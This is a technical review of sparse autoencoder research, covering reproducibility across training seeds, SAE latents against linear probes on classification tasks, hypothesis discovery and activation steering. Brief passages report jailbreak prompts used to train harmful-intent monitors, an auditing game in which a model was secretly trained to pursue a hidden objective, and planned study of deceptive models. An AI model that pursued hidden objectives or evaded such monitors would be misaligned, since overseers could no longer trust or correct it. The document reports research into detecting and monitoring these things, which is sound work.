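If autoencoders find features that exist in the model, two trained from different random starts should find many of the same ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if its dictionary vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with any dictionary vector from that run. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none.

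These matches are far above chance. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so the best of 16,384 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given vector. The matches also limit how much lazy training can explain. If the vectors in two runs had to stay within 37 degrees of independent random starts and both moved as far as possible toward the same feature, their cosine would typically be 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Even with the most favorable starting points, it would be about 0.5. Most of the GPT-2 latents must therefore have moved well beyond what the soft-frozen constraint allows.

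Removing the latents that reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many of the latents that almost never reappeared. These unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their descriptions, compared with 11 percent for the stable latents.

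Even so, the unstable latents together occupied a similar, lower-dimensional part of the activation space in every run, and each run apparently divided it up differently. A latent that fails to reappear can still represent something real, if the autoencoder had several equally good ways to represent it.

Stability across runs may depend strongly on training length. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with that of random dictionaries. With little compute, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5 percent of the random value. Longer training made the dictionary vectors agree more, but agreement on when the latents were active and what they did lagged behind. This fits the early plateau that Korznikov and colleagues observed. Autoencoders may first reconstruct from nearly random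 directions and align with reproducible ones only after the loss has almost stopped improving.

### Random latents as a null for patching

A trained autoencoder can also provide its own random baseline. In patching, researchers change a latent's value during a run and measure the effect on the output. Changing almost any latent has some effect, so researchers need a baseline to judge the effect of a supposedly meaningful one.

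*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* compares each candidate with randomly chosen latents from the same autoencoder. The model is a small network that forecasts implied volatility (the size of future price swings that option prices suggest) for a fund that tracks the American stock market. The relevant concepts are known in advance, as in board games. By the usual standards, five families of concepts looked stable across random seeds.

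Moneyness, which describes where an option's strike price lies relative to the current market price, was the only one of the five families to pass the patching test. Its latents had 4.49 times the effect of random latents. For the other four families, the average effect was no larger than that of random latents. Linear probes could still recover several quantities in those four families from the autoencoder's latents, with an $R^2$ between 0.27 and 0.49. The autoencoder had therefore encoded information that the network barely used for its forecasts, at least through the patched latents.

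## Sparse autoencoder latents against linear probes

Random baselines show whether training an autoencoder improves its scores, but not whether a simpler method would work better. For detecting a concept in a network's activations, the simpler method is a linear probe trained directly on them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared such probes with probes on sparse autoencoder latents across 113 classification tasks and found no consistent advantage for the latents.

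A sparse autoencoder computes its latents from the model's activations, so the latents cannot contain information that the activations lack, and imperfect reconstruction suggests that they contain less. With plenty of clean labels, a probe on the raw activations should therefore outperform one on the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that the latents would help when labels were few or unreliable. Each activation vector of Gemma-2-9B, their main model, has 3,584 entries, so a probe trained on 50 texts has far more weights than examples and can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. If a few latents already correspond to the concept, a probe that uses only those latents has less opportunity to fit such patterns.

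### Building a probe from latents

The tasks ask, for example, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens. For each text, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where probes on raw activations did best, and repeated the core experiments on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. The autoencoders came from two public collections, Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) and Llama Scope (TopK).

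An autoencoder can have a million latents, so the first step is to choose a few. If $m_i^{+}$ is the average value of latent $i$ over the training texts that have the property, and $m_i^{-}$ its average over those that don't, each latent gets the score

$$\Delta_i = \big| m_i^{+} - m_i^{-} \big| .$$

The probe is a logistic regression on the $k$ latents with the highest scores, with an L1 penalty that can drop some of them. The score depends on a latent's scale as well as its reliability. A latent that is 1 on every text with the property and 0 on every other text has a score of 1. A latent that averages 12 on one group and 10 on the other has a score of 2 and ranks higher, even if its values overlap heavily between the groups.

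Kantamneni and colleagues built probes from $k$ latents, with $k = 16$ for interpretability and $k = 128$ for accuracy. On almost every dataset, performance kept rising as they added latents, so a few latents rarely captured everything relevant to the task. Autoencoders with a higher L0 also gave better probes, but dictionary size had little effect.

They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most), nearest neighbors, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network. They tuned each over ten settings. Plain logistic regression, one of the simplest of the five, performed best most often.

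### Four difficult conditions

A researcher with several probing methods has to choose one before seeing the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated this choice in their "quiver of arrows" comparison. For each dataset, they picked the raw-activation method with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. Then they added the latent probes to the set of methods and repeated the choice. The difference between the two test scores measures how much the latent probes add to the other methods. It is negative if a latent probe scores highest in validation but does worse on the test data than the raw-activation method chosen first.

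| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result for latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training texts | Quiver | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training texts | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5 to 95 percent of texts with the property | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0 to 50 percent of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one latent probe | No meaningful gain at any level |
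| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, 8 datasets | Logistic regression against one latent probe | Often worse |

Under standard conditions, the procedure selected a latent probe for 14 of the 113 datasets. The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resembled the test data. On Llama, the latents didn't help under any of the first four conditions either, except on a few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat the covariate shift test on Llama.

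The result for scarce data depends partly on tie-breaking. With only a few training texts, several methods often have perfect validation scores, and Kantamneni and colleagues chose the latents in those cases. At the smallest training sizes, the quiver therefore shows what happens when a researcher uses latents by default. Tie-breaking does not explain the overall result, because the best latent probe also lost on average in a direct comparison with the best baseline.

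The latents sometimes failed under covariate shift. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", with English training texts and French test texts. A single latent did this almost perfectly in English but had an AUROC of only 0.64 in French, because it had learned the English words rather than the concept of a living room. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one.

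They also considered whether the probes had picked up latents that matched the training texts by accident. One language model described eight latents per task, another ranked them by relevance, and the researchers removed the least relevant. On two of three tasks, this raised AUROC on the shifted texts by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. Rankings based on the descriptions were also unreliable. For "living room", the latent ranked last, which was described as being about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French texts.

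### Advantages that disappeared

The project had started more promisingly. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels had wanted the autoencoders to do better than the baselines. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how they repeatedly found an advantage for the latents, which disappeared when they tried harder to find a good baseline.

At first, the latents seemed to do better than linear probes on some of the noisiest datasets. But Kantamneni and Engels had been taking the best test score among several probes, which favors whichever method has more attempts. Suppose two probes are equally good and their test scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. Reporting the higher score then adds 1.1 points on average. When Kantamneni and Engels chose by validation score instead, they could no longer reliably predict which method would do better.

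A second advantage came from using all the tokens in a text. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), had trained classifiers to detect prompts about biological weapons, using each latent's maximum over the whole prompt. The latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on synthetic prompts, but slightly worse on human prompts. They did best on synthetic prompts translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for raw activations. The team had trained the autoencoder mostly on biology text, and described the work as preliminary experiments on a single task.

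Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same pooling on 60 of their datasets. With only the last token, latents had beaten the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. With pooling, they beat a last-token baseline on 19.6 percent. However, the latent probe now had access to every token and the baseline did not. Taking the maximum of each raw activation entry, as the 2024 study had done, is a poor remedy because a single entry usually has no meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to weight:

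$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}} .$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ is an ordinary linear probe. With this baseline included, and with both pooled and last-token probes allowed on each side, the latents won on 8.7 percent of datasets. On a sample of 60, that is about five wins instead of twelve.

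The third advantage was in finding faults in the data. One dataset mixed human writing with text by ChatGPT. A single latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mainly active on punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a period and the human texts with a space, so a probe could do well without detecting anything about style. The latent made this easy to notice. When the ordinary logistic regression probe was later run over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

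Something similar happened with CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent appeared to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many labeled grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority label differed from CoLA's for a quarter of them. The raw-activation probe also identified mislabeled sentences, including the tobacco example.

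Over all the sentences, the latent and the raw probe were about equally accurate on the corrected labels. The latent did considerably better on the sentences whose original labels were wrong, perhaps because a single latent has little freedom to fit bad labels. It must therefore have done worse on the sentences whose original labels were right.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, all on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs had slightly higher probing scores, but the trend was not statistically significant. They did reconstruct activations better than older designs at the same sparsity.

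### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar outcome on a practical task, detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. Their team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and produced the Gemma Scope autoencoders. They argued that if autoencoders were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already be competitive on some task people care about.

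The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained a harmful-looking request inside an innocent instruction, such as an instruction to count the request's words. A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were absent from training. Smith and colleagues expected a probe on a few latents to do better on this shifted set because it would depend on the essential concepts rather than incidental features of the training prompts.

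The linear probe generalized better to the shifted prompts than probes on the latents did. Trained on the raw activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, it had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. No single latent could separate even the training prompts well. Probes on about 20 latents did almost perfectly on prompts like those in training, but distinctly worse on the shifted set. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

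Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions to find out whether it had lost the information or only spread it over many latents. These probes scored only 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower for the shifted set. On the shifted set, probes on the original activations misordered about one in a thousand pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt, while probes on the reconstructions misordered about one in twenty. Further training on chat data reduced the 0.048 drop to 0.039. The autoencoder evidently discards information that matters for recognizing harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and a test on familiar prompts alone would have missed this almost completely.

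The latents were useful in preparing the data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which led Smith and colleagues to realize that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, and the removal probably helped the linear probe too. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, but accepted that the baseline of Kantamneni and colleagues might have revealed it.

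Smith and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes for the failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or its definition may depend on the people who labeled the data. The autoencoder may have missed directions that matter. It may also represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case restricting a probe to a few latents would not protect against them. They became unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task.

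The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and turn to other subjects, such as comparing models and studying models trained to be deceptive. The probing result alone would not have been enough for this decision, and they also cited the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, failures in steering and in removing knowledge from models, and known defects of the latents. They speculated that the field had invested too much in the method, but expected it to remain useful for exploring unexplained behavior. They also saw a practical use for linear probes, the winning baseline, which need little enough compute to monitor deployed models.

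### Could a perfect autoencoder lose?

In the discussion of the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that sparse probing is a poor test of whether autoencoders work, because even an autoencoder that split activations into exactly the right concepts might not give probes that generalize better. Marks argued that the experiments test whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and had seen no strong reason to expect that they would.

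A reader of the post by Kantamneni and Engels gave more specific reasons. A concept may not exist as a direction at the chosen layer, or may consist of too many elementary features for 16 or 128 latents to cover. A probe on raw activations can still combine thousands of weak clues. The reader also thought it unfair to use one layer for every task, especially a layer chosen because the baselines did best there. One reply was that this could favor the baselines but probably didn't make much difference.

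Another commenter supposed that the model has its own concept, "schmarmful" intent, which correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. An autoencoder that found the model's concept would score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels, but it would be a better guide to how the model works. This resembles the defense of autoencoders on random transformers, where a low-level description may be the correct one. On this argument, autoencoders could still find real features, but they would be less useful for detecting harmful requests.

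A member of the DeepMind team answered that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. This argument is convincing as a guide to choosing a monitoring tool, but Marks's objection is stronger when the question is whether the latents are the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues support that objection with their finding that partly frozen autoencoders come close to trained ones in sparse probing. Since the score depends so little on the dictionary, it is weak evidence for or against the dictionary's quality.

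Results from 2026 mostly confirm that latents do not beat raw activations when the labels are good. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reran the sparse-probing task and got the same score, 92.21, for latents and raw activations. A learned dictionary with an encoder that searches for the best sparse code of each input, much like the sparse coding encoder in the 2011 image experiments, scored 92.38. On eight datasets with Gemma-2-2B, this method beat a TopK autoencoder every time, by 1.2 points on average, and beat raw activations on six, with an average gain of only 0.2 points. Some of the autoencoder's deficit therefore seems to come from its one-step encoder rather than from sparsity.

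Some classification results do favor latents. Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that latents beat hidden states on safety-related datasets. They used the whole dictionary, pooled over tokens and turned each latent into a yes-or-no value, while their baseline used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they converted their own pooled latents to yes-or-no values. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), warns against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone, because the two studies also used different classifiers and chose latents differently.

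The 113 tasks have become a benchmark for other methods. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses them to compare a model's own neurons with learned dictionaries. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects latents by the same difference in means to compare them with linear and attention probes.

### Known and unknown concepts

A comparison on labeled tasks leaves out the main attraction of an autoencoder, which is that it needs no labels. On this basis, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, distinguished acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. The concept is an input to the first kind of task, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, and the output of the second, such as finding what the headlines that people click on have in common.

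A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that it makes people click on a headline.

Peng and colleagues point out that the well-known negative results, in probing, unlearning and steering, all concern known concepts. These tasks have good alternatives to autoencoders. A probe can use everything in the activations, and a prompt can often steer a chatbot because it already follows instructions. But probes and prompts don't help a researcher who does not know what to probe or ask for. An autoencoder provides a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search and still long enough to include some the researcher did not expect.

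A latent's errors also matter less in discovery than in detection. If a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about protests, it makes a bad detector. But a researcher who only wants the idea can write it down, have a person or a language model check every headline for it, and use those new labels instead of the latent to test the connection with clicks.

In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on a neutrino detector model predicted the error in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single sparse autoencoder latent passed the paper's validation tests for this quantity. However, the autoencoder had separate latents for two kinds of detector activity that principal component analysis, which also uses no labels, merged into one direction.

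The title of the first version of Peng and colleagues' paper, from June 2025, advised against using autoencoders to act on known concepts. The version published at ICML in 2026 dropped that half of the title and mentions increasingly positive results for known concepts as well. Discovering unknown concepts is a different task from acting on known ones, so the known-concept results should not settle whether autoencoders are useful. But this distinction does not show that autoencoders are good at discovery, which would also require them to beat other discovery methods.

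### Generating hypotheses from text

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of this kind. The position paper has the same five authors, so its main quantitative evidence comes from their own work. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from a collection of texts and a quantity to explain, such as news headlines and the number of clicks each received.

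It first trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings, with one vector per headline or speech rather than one per token. A statistical model then selects the latents that best predict the target. One option is the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty that sets most weights to zero. Finally, a language model compares texts that strongly activate a selected latent with texts that don't activate it, and describes the difference. If the description is "mentions being surprised or shocked", the hypothesis is that such headlines get more clicks.

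One baseline used the same procedure without the autoencoder, selecting entries of the embeddings directly. Others asked a language model for hypotheses, or used topic models (which group words that tend to occur together) or short word sequences. Movva and colleagues report in their abstract that the method's F1 was at least 0.06 higher than the baselines' on artificial datasets where the correct hypotheses were known. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings. It needed 10 to 100 times less computation than recent methods based on language models. Peng and colleagues report that human raters also judged its hypotheses more helpful.

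These gains are substantial, and the version without an autoencoder is the right kind of control because it uses the same embeddings and later steps. A random encoder would be a useful addition, since completely random latents did much better than chance at sparse probing in Chanin's tests, and some might also predict clicks. Even if they did, a language model might not be able to turn them into clear hypotheses, and training the encoder probably helps with that.

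*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes a growing use of sparse autoencoders to generate hypotheses in social science, and stresses that testing has to keep up with the number of candidates. A researcher who checks 10,000 latents unrelated to the target at the usual 5 percent significance level will find about 500 that seem to predict it. Each hypothesis is an ordinary sentence, so researchers can test it on texts that were not used to select it. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step to account for other variables the researcher specifies.

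The texts can also be written by language models. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for unexpected differences between the answers of several chatbots. They found, for instance, that GPT-OSS-120B presents information in tables more often than a large Qwen model does. Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda co-wrote both this paper and the DeepMind report of March 2025. Peng and colleagues cite a similar analysis of the human ratings used to train chatbots, which found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

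Peng and colleagues' other main example is a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and the model then ended that line with "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model was planning ahead. Few people would have thought to train a probe for this planning, but Peng and colleagues report no comparison with another method of finding it.

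### Baselines for discovery

The dataset faults that Kantamneni and colleagues found were unknown concepts in the sense of Peng and colleagues, since no one had set out to look for final periods. The raw-activation probe also revealed them once someone thought of running it on unrelated text, so simple baselines can make such discoveries too. The latents were still more practical, because public tools already show descriptions and example texts for each one. They may also have an advantage in principle. A single probe gives one direction that mixes everything useful for the task, and Kantamneni and Engels expected their baseline to fail if the accidental pattern were only the second or third most important.

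Auditing a model for hidden problems is another task where the goal is unknown at the start. Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams tried to find the objective a model had secretly been trained to pursue. Sparse autoencoders seemed valuable in the game, but Marks notes that semantic search, which finds training texts by meaning without looking inside the model, later proved a good baseline. Marks took this mainly as a sign that the task was easier than it had looked, which made success at it weaker evidence for interpretability methods in general.

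Marks also described an intermediate case, in which researchers know which concept they want to remove from a classifier but have no data that isolates it. For example, a classifier that predicts professions from biographies may rely on gender, as in the SAEBench test for spurious correlations. Someone who can read the descriptions of latents can switch off those for gender without any gender labels, which a linear probe would need. Again, a simple baseline did well, this time deleting gendered words from the biographies. Marks accepted that the task had therefore been easier than expected, and became less confident that the method would work on more complicated ones. Marks still thought the argument held in principle, because interpretability could solve this kind of problem when almost no other technique could. Another commenter doubted that the situation would arise often, since researchers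 could put the same effort into collecting the missing data.

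## Steering with sparse autoencoder latents against prompts and simple vectors

Steering, like detection, usually starts from a concept the researcher can already name. If a latent responds to mentions of baseball, adding a multiple of its dictionary vector to the activations should make the model bring up baseball. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of steering with prompting, fine-tuning and a simple vector computed from two averages. Prompting scored highest by a wide margin, and the latents scored lower than the simple vector.

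### Concepts and training data

AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of the Gemma Scope autoencoders' latents. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists these descriptions, most of which were written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o-mini. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of layers 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 in Gemma-2-9B, using the chat versions of both models. Every concept therefore comes with a latent that supposedly represents it, which ought to favor the autoencoders.

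The supervised methods learn each concept from 144 pairs of instructions and responses. For half of the pairs, GPT-4o-mini wrote a response that includes the concept. For the other half, the Gemma model answered as it normally would. The detection test also contains harder negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

### Two sources for a steering vector

The difference-in-means method runs the model on both halves of the examples and records the activations at one layer. If $H^+$ contains the activations from responses with the concept and $H^-$ those from responses without it, the vector is

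$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h .$$

Wu and colleagues scale $w$ to length one and steer by adding $\alpha w$ to each activation $h$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose the activations have two entries and average (4, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it. The difference between these averages is (3, 0), which scales to $w = (1, 0)$. Steering with $\alpha = 2$ then turns the activation (1, 2) into (3, 2).

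The subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets. Since GPT-4o-mini wrote one set and Gemma the other, the vector may also contain a difference in writing style.

Steering with an autoencoder uses the same addition, $h + \alpha d_j$, where $d_j$ is the decoder vector of latent $j$. It requires no examples of the concept, and the label only determines which latent to use.

Some researchers instead clamp the latent. They set its value $z_j$ to a constant $c$, decode, and add back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, the result simplifies to $h + (c - z_j)\,d_j$, so the steering is weaker where the latent is already active. In AxBench, clamping did worse than addition, averaging 0.088 against 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 2.

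### Scores on the two tasks

For detection, each method rates how strongly a text expresses the concept, and the score is the AUROC. For steering, the model answers ten instructions per concept at 14 different strengths. Five of the instructions serve to choose the strength and the other five to score it. GPT-4o-mini rates every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it includes the concept ($c$), whether it follows the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

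$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A fluent, helpful answer that never mentions the concept gets 0, and so does an answer that repeats the concept endlessly and ignores the question.

The table gives averages over the four layers, except for full fine-tuning, which covers only Gemma-2-2B and 20 concepts. LoRA trains small additions to the weight matrices, and LoReFT trains a small change to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both tasks.

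| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Much of the detection deficit comes from bad labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words does almost exactly as well. Many Neuronpedia labels describe particular words rather than abstract ideas, and Wu and colleagues say the word counts exploit statistical quirks of text written by language models. The detection task is therefore too easy to reveal much about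 the better methods.

A method that is good at detection is not necessarily good at steering. The linear probe is nearly the best detector but one of the worst steering vectors. Using the training examples to choose latents made steering slightly worse. Difference in means beats the latents by 0.074 points and wins 58.7 percent of the direct comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. That lead is small compared with the gap between either method and prompting, and difference in means needed labeled examples that the autoencoder did not use.

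The score for prompting rises from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while steering with latents stays near 0.165 on both. Prompting is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants text about a topic such as baseball. The comparison with difference in means is better evidence about the latents, because both methods add one vector to the same activations. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the latents' poor result is partly due to the quality of the labels.

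### Choosing latents by their effect

A latent's label describes the texts that activate it, which may not match its effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench used the wrong latents for steering, and they proposed a test for finding better ones.

The test first multiplies a latent's decoder vector by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are those the latent should promote. It then gives the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raises the latent by a large amount. If the best-placed of the 20 tokens now has rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and probability $p$, the output score is

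$$S_{\text{out}} = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p ,$$

minus the same quantity without the intervention, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt. The test costs one run of the model per latent and needs no examples of the concept. A separate input score measures how many of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly are among the same 20.

Few latents have both a high input score and a high output score. A latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it made the model write "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". Amplifying a latent in layer 22 with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write a readable sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. High input scores are typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones.

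Arad and colleagues found that latents with higher output scores also put more of their 20 tokens into generated text. Random subsets of the same size did not improve, so the gain does not come from having fewer latents. But the output score and this measure of success count the same tokens, so some agreement is expected. AxBench is a more independent test because a judge looks for the labeled concept. The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. Arad and colleagues ran the experiments in the second and third rows and took the other results from AxBench.

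| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered latents score about three times as high as those in AxBench, but the filter accounts for only part of this. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, filtering raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement over AxBench was present before any filtering, which they suggest could be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. The other methods were not rerun, and their scores might have changed too, since a rerun can more than double the latents' score.

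Filtering also changes which concepts are compared, since the filtered average covers only concepts whose latents passed, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method. When a concept's latent fails, the filter drops the concept instead of finding a better latent, which doesn't help someone who wants to steer toward that concept. Even in this favorable comparison, the latents score below LoRA and LoReFT at both layers and reach about half the score of prompting. The reply closes much of the gap to the supervised methods for some concepts, and it makes a good case that AxBench underrated the latents relative to difference in means.

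Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the labels instead. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts by topic, and matched each tag with the latents whose activity best predicted it. After filtering, they kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. On Gemma-2-9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. A sample of 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as latents had in AxBench, so the original result was not due to an unlucky choice of latents.

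Their pipeline included the output score of Arad and colleagues, but removing it lowered performance only modestly. So when labels are accurate, a latent's activity seems to predict its effect better than the work of Arad and colleagues suggests. Prompting also improved with the new labels, probably because a tag like "baseball" is a simpler target than a typical Neuronpedia description. This supports the suspicion that selected concepts are easier for every method. The approach also needs labeled data, so it loses one of the autoencoder's advantages over difference in means.

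Some results do put latents ahead of simpler methods. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models toward step-by-step reasoning and reports that a latent improved accuracy more than a difference-in-means vector on every model tested. The vector transferred poorly to a second set of problems. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) combined 100 latents on Gemma-2-9B and scored above a prompt in five of seven target modes. However, each of those scores is the best across 17 strengths and two budget settings, while a fixed prompt has no such settings.

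### Random vectors as a control

AxBench has no random vector among its baselines. One would probably score close to zero, because a random vector is unlikely to introduce a named concept and the harmonic mean is zero when the concept is absent. A random vector could more easily score well on measures that reward making a behavior rarer, since almost any damage to the model can do that.

Difference-in-means vectors mostly pass their control tests. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on seven behaviors, such as flattery and refusal. The effects measured while choosing the settings correlated strongly with the effects on new examples (rank correlation 0.945). The vectors did substantially better than random vectors of the same length. They also beat vectors computed from the same texts by the same method but with shuffled labels, which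 removes the concept. Even an effect that is specific to the concept can come with a loss of general ability. When Raj allowed a loss of at most one percentage point on general knowledge and reasoning tests, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings kept both their effect and the model's abilities on new data.

Steering with a random vector can also change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a direction from a probe to steer story generation toward or away from social events. At the highest strength, a random direction lowered the rate of social events by 7.8 percentage points. Compared with the random direction, the probe's direction lowered the rate by 24.9 points when steering away from social events and raised it by 33.9 points when steering toward them. Without the control, the whole drop would have been attributed to the probe's direction, although about a quarter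 of it was a general effect of disturbing the model. This estimate rests on a single random direction.

Random directions may also be too easy to beat, because a model's activations rarely point that way. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore added comparison vectors for other tasks, all of equal length. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison vectors exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three vectors for something else reached 0.61 to 0.67, so a test with only the random vector would have made the steering look specific to the target task.

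### Random latents as a control

With a sparse autoencoder, other latents from the same dictionary can serve as these meaningful comparison vectors. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) used both other latents and random directions as controls on Qwen3-1.7B. Suppressing three related latents at once turned 7 of 72 answers into empty templates, such as a soup recipe with code-like placeholders for ingredients. Random directions that changed the activations by a similar amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers. Suppressing five other sets of three latents produced no placeholders in 360 answers, although it damaged the text in other ways.

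The random directions also harmed the text, reducing the variety of words by about a third. The usual automatic checks for broken text flag very short answers and repeated words, but they did not flag some outputs whose variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

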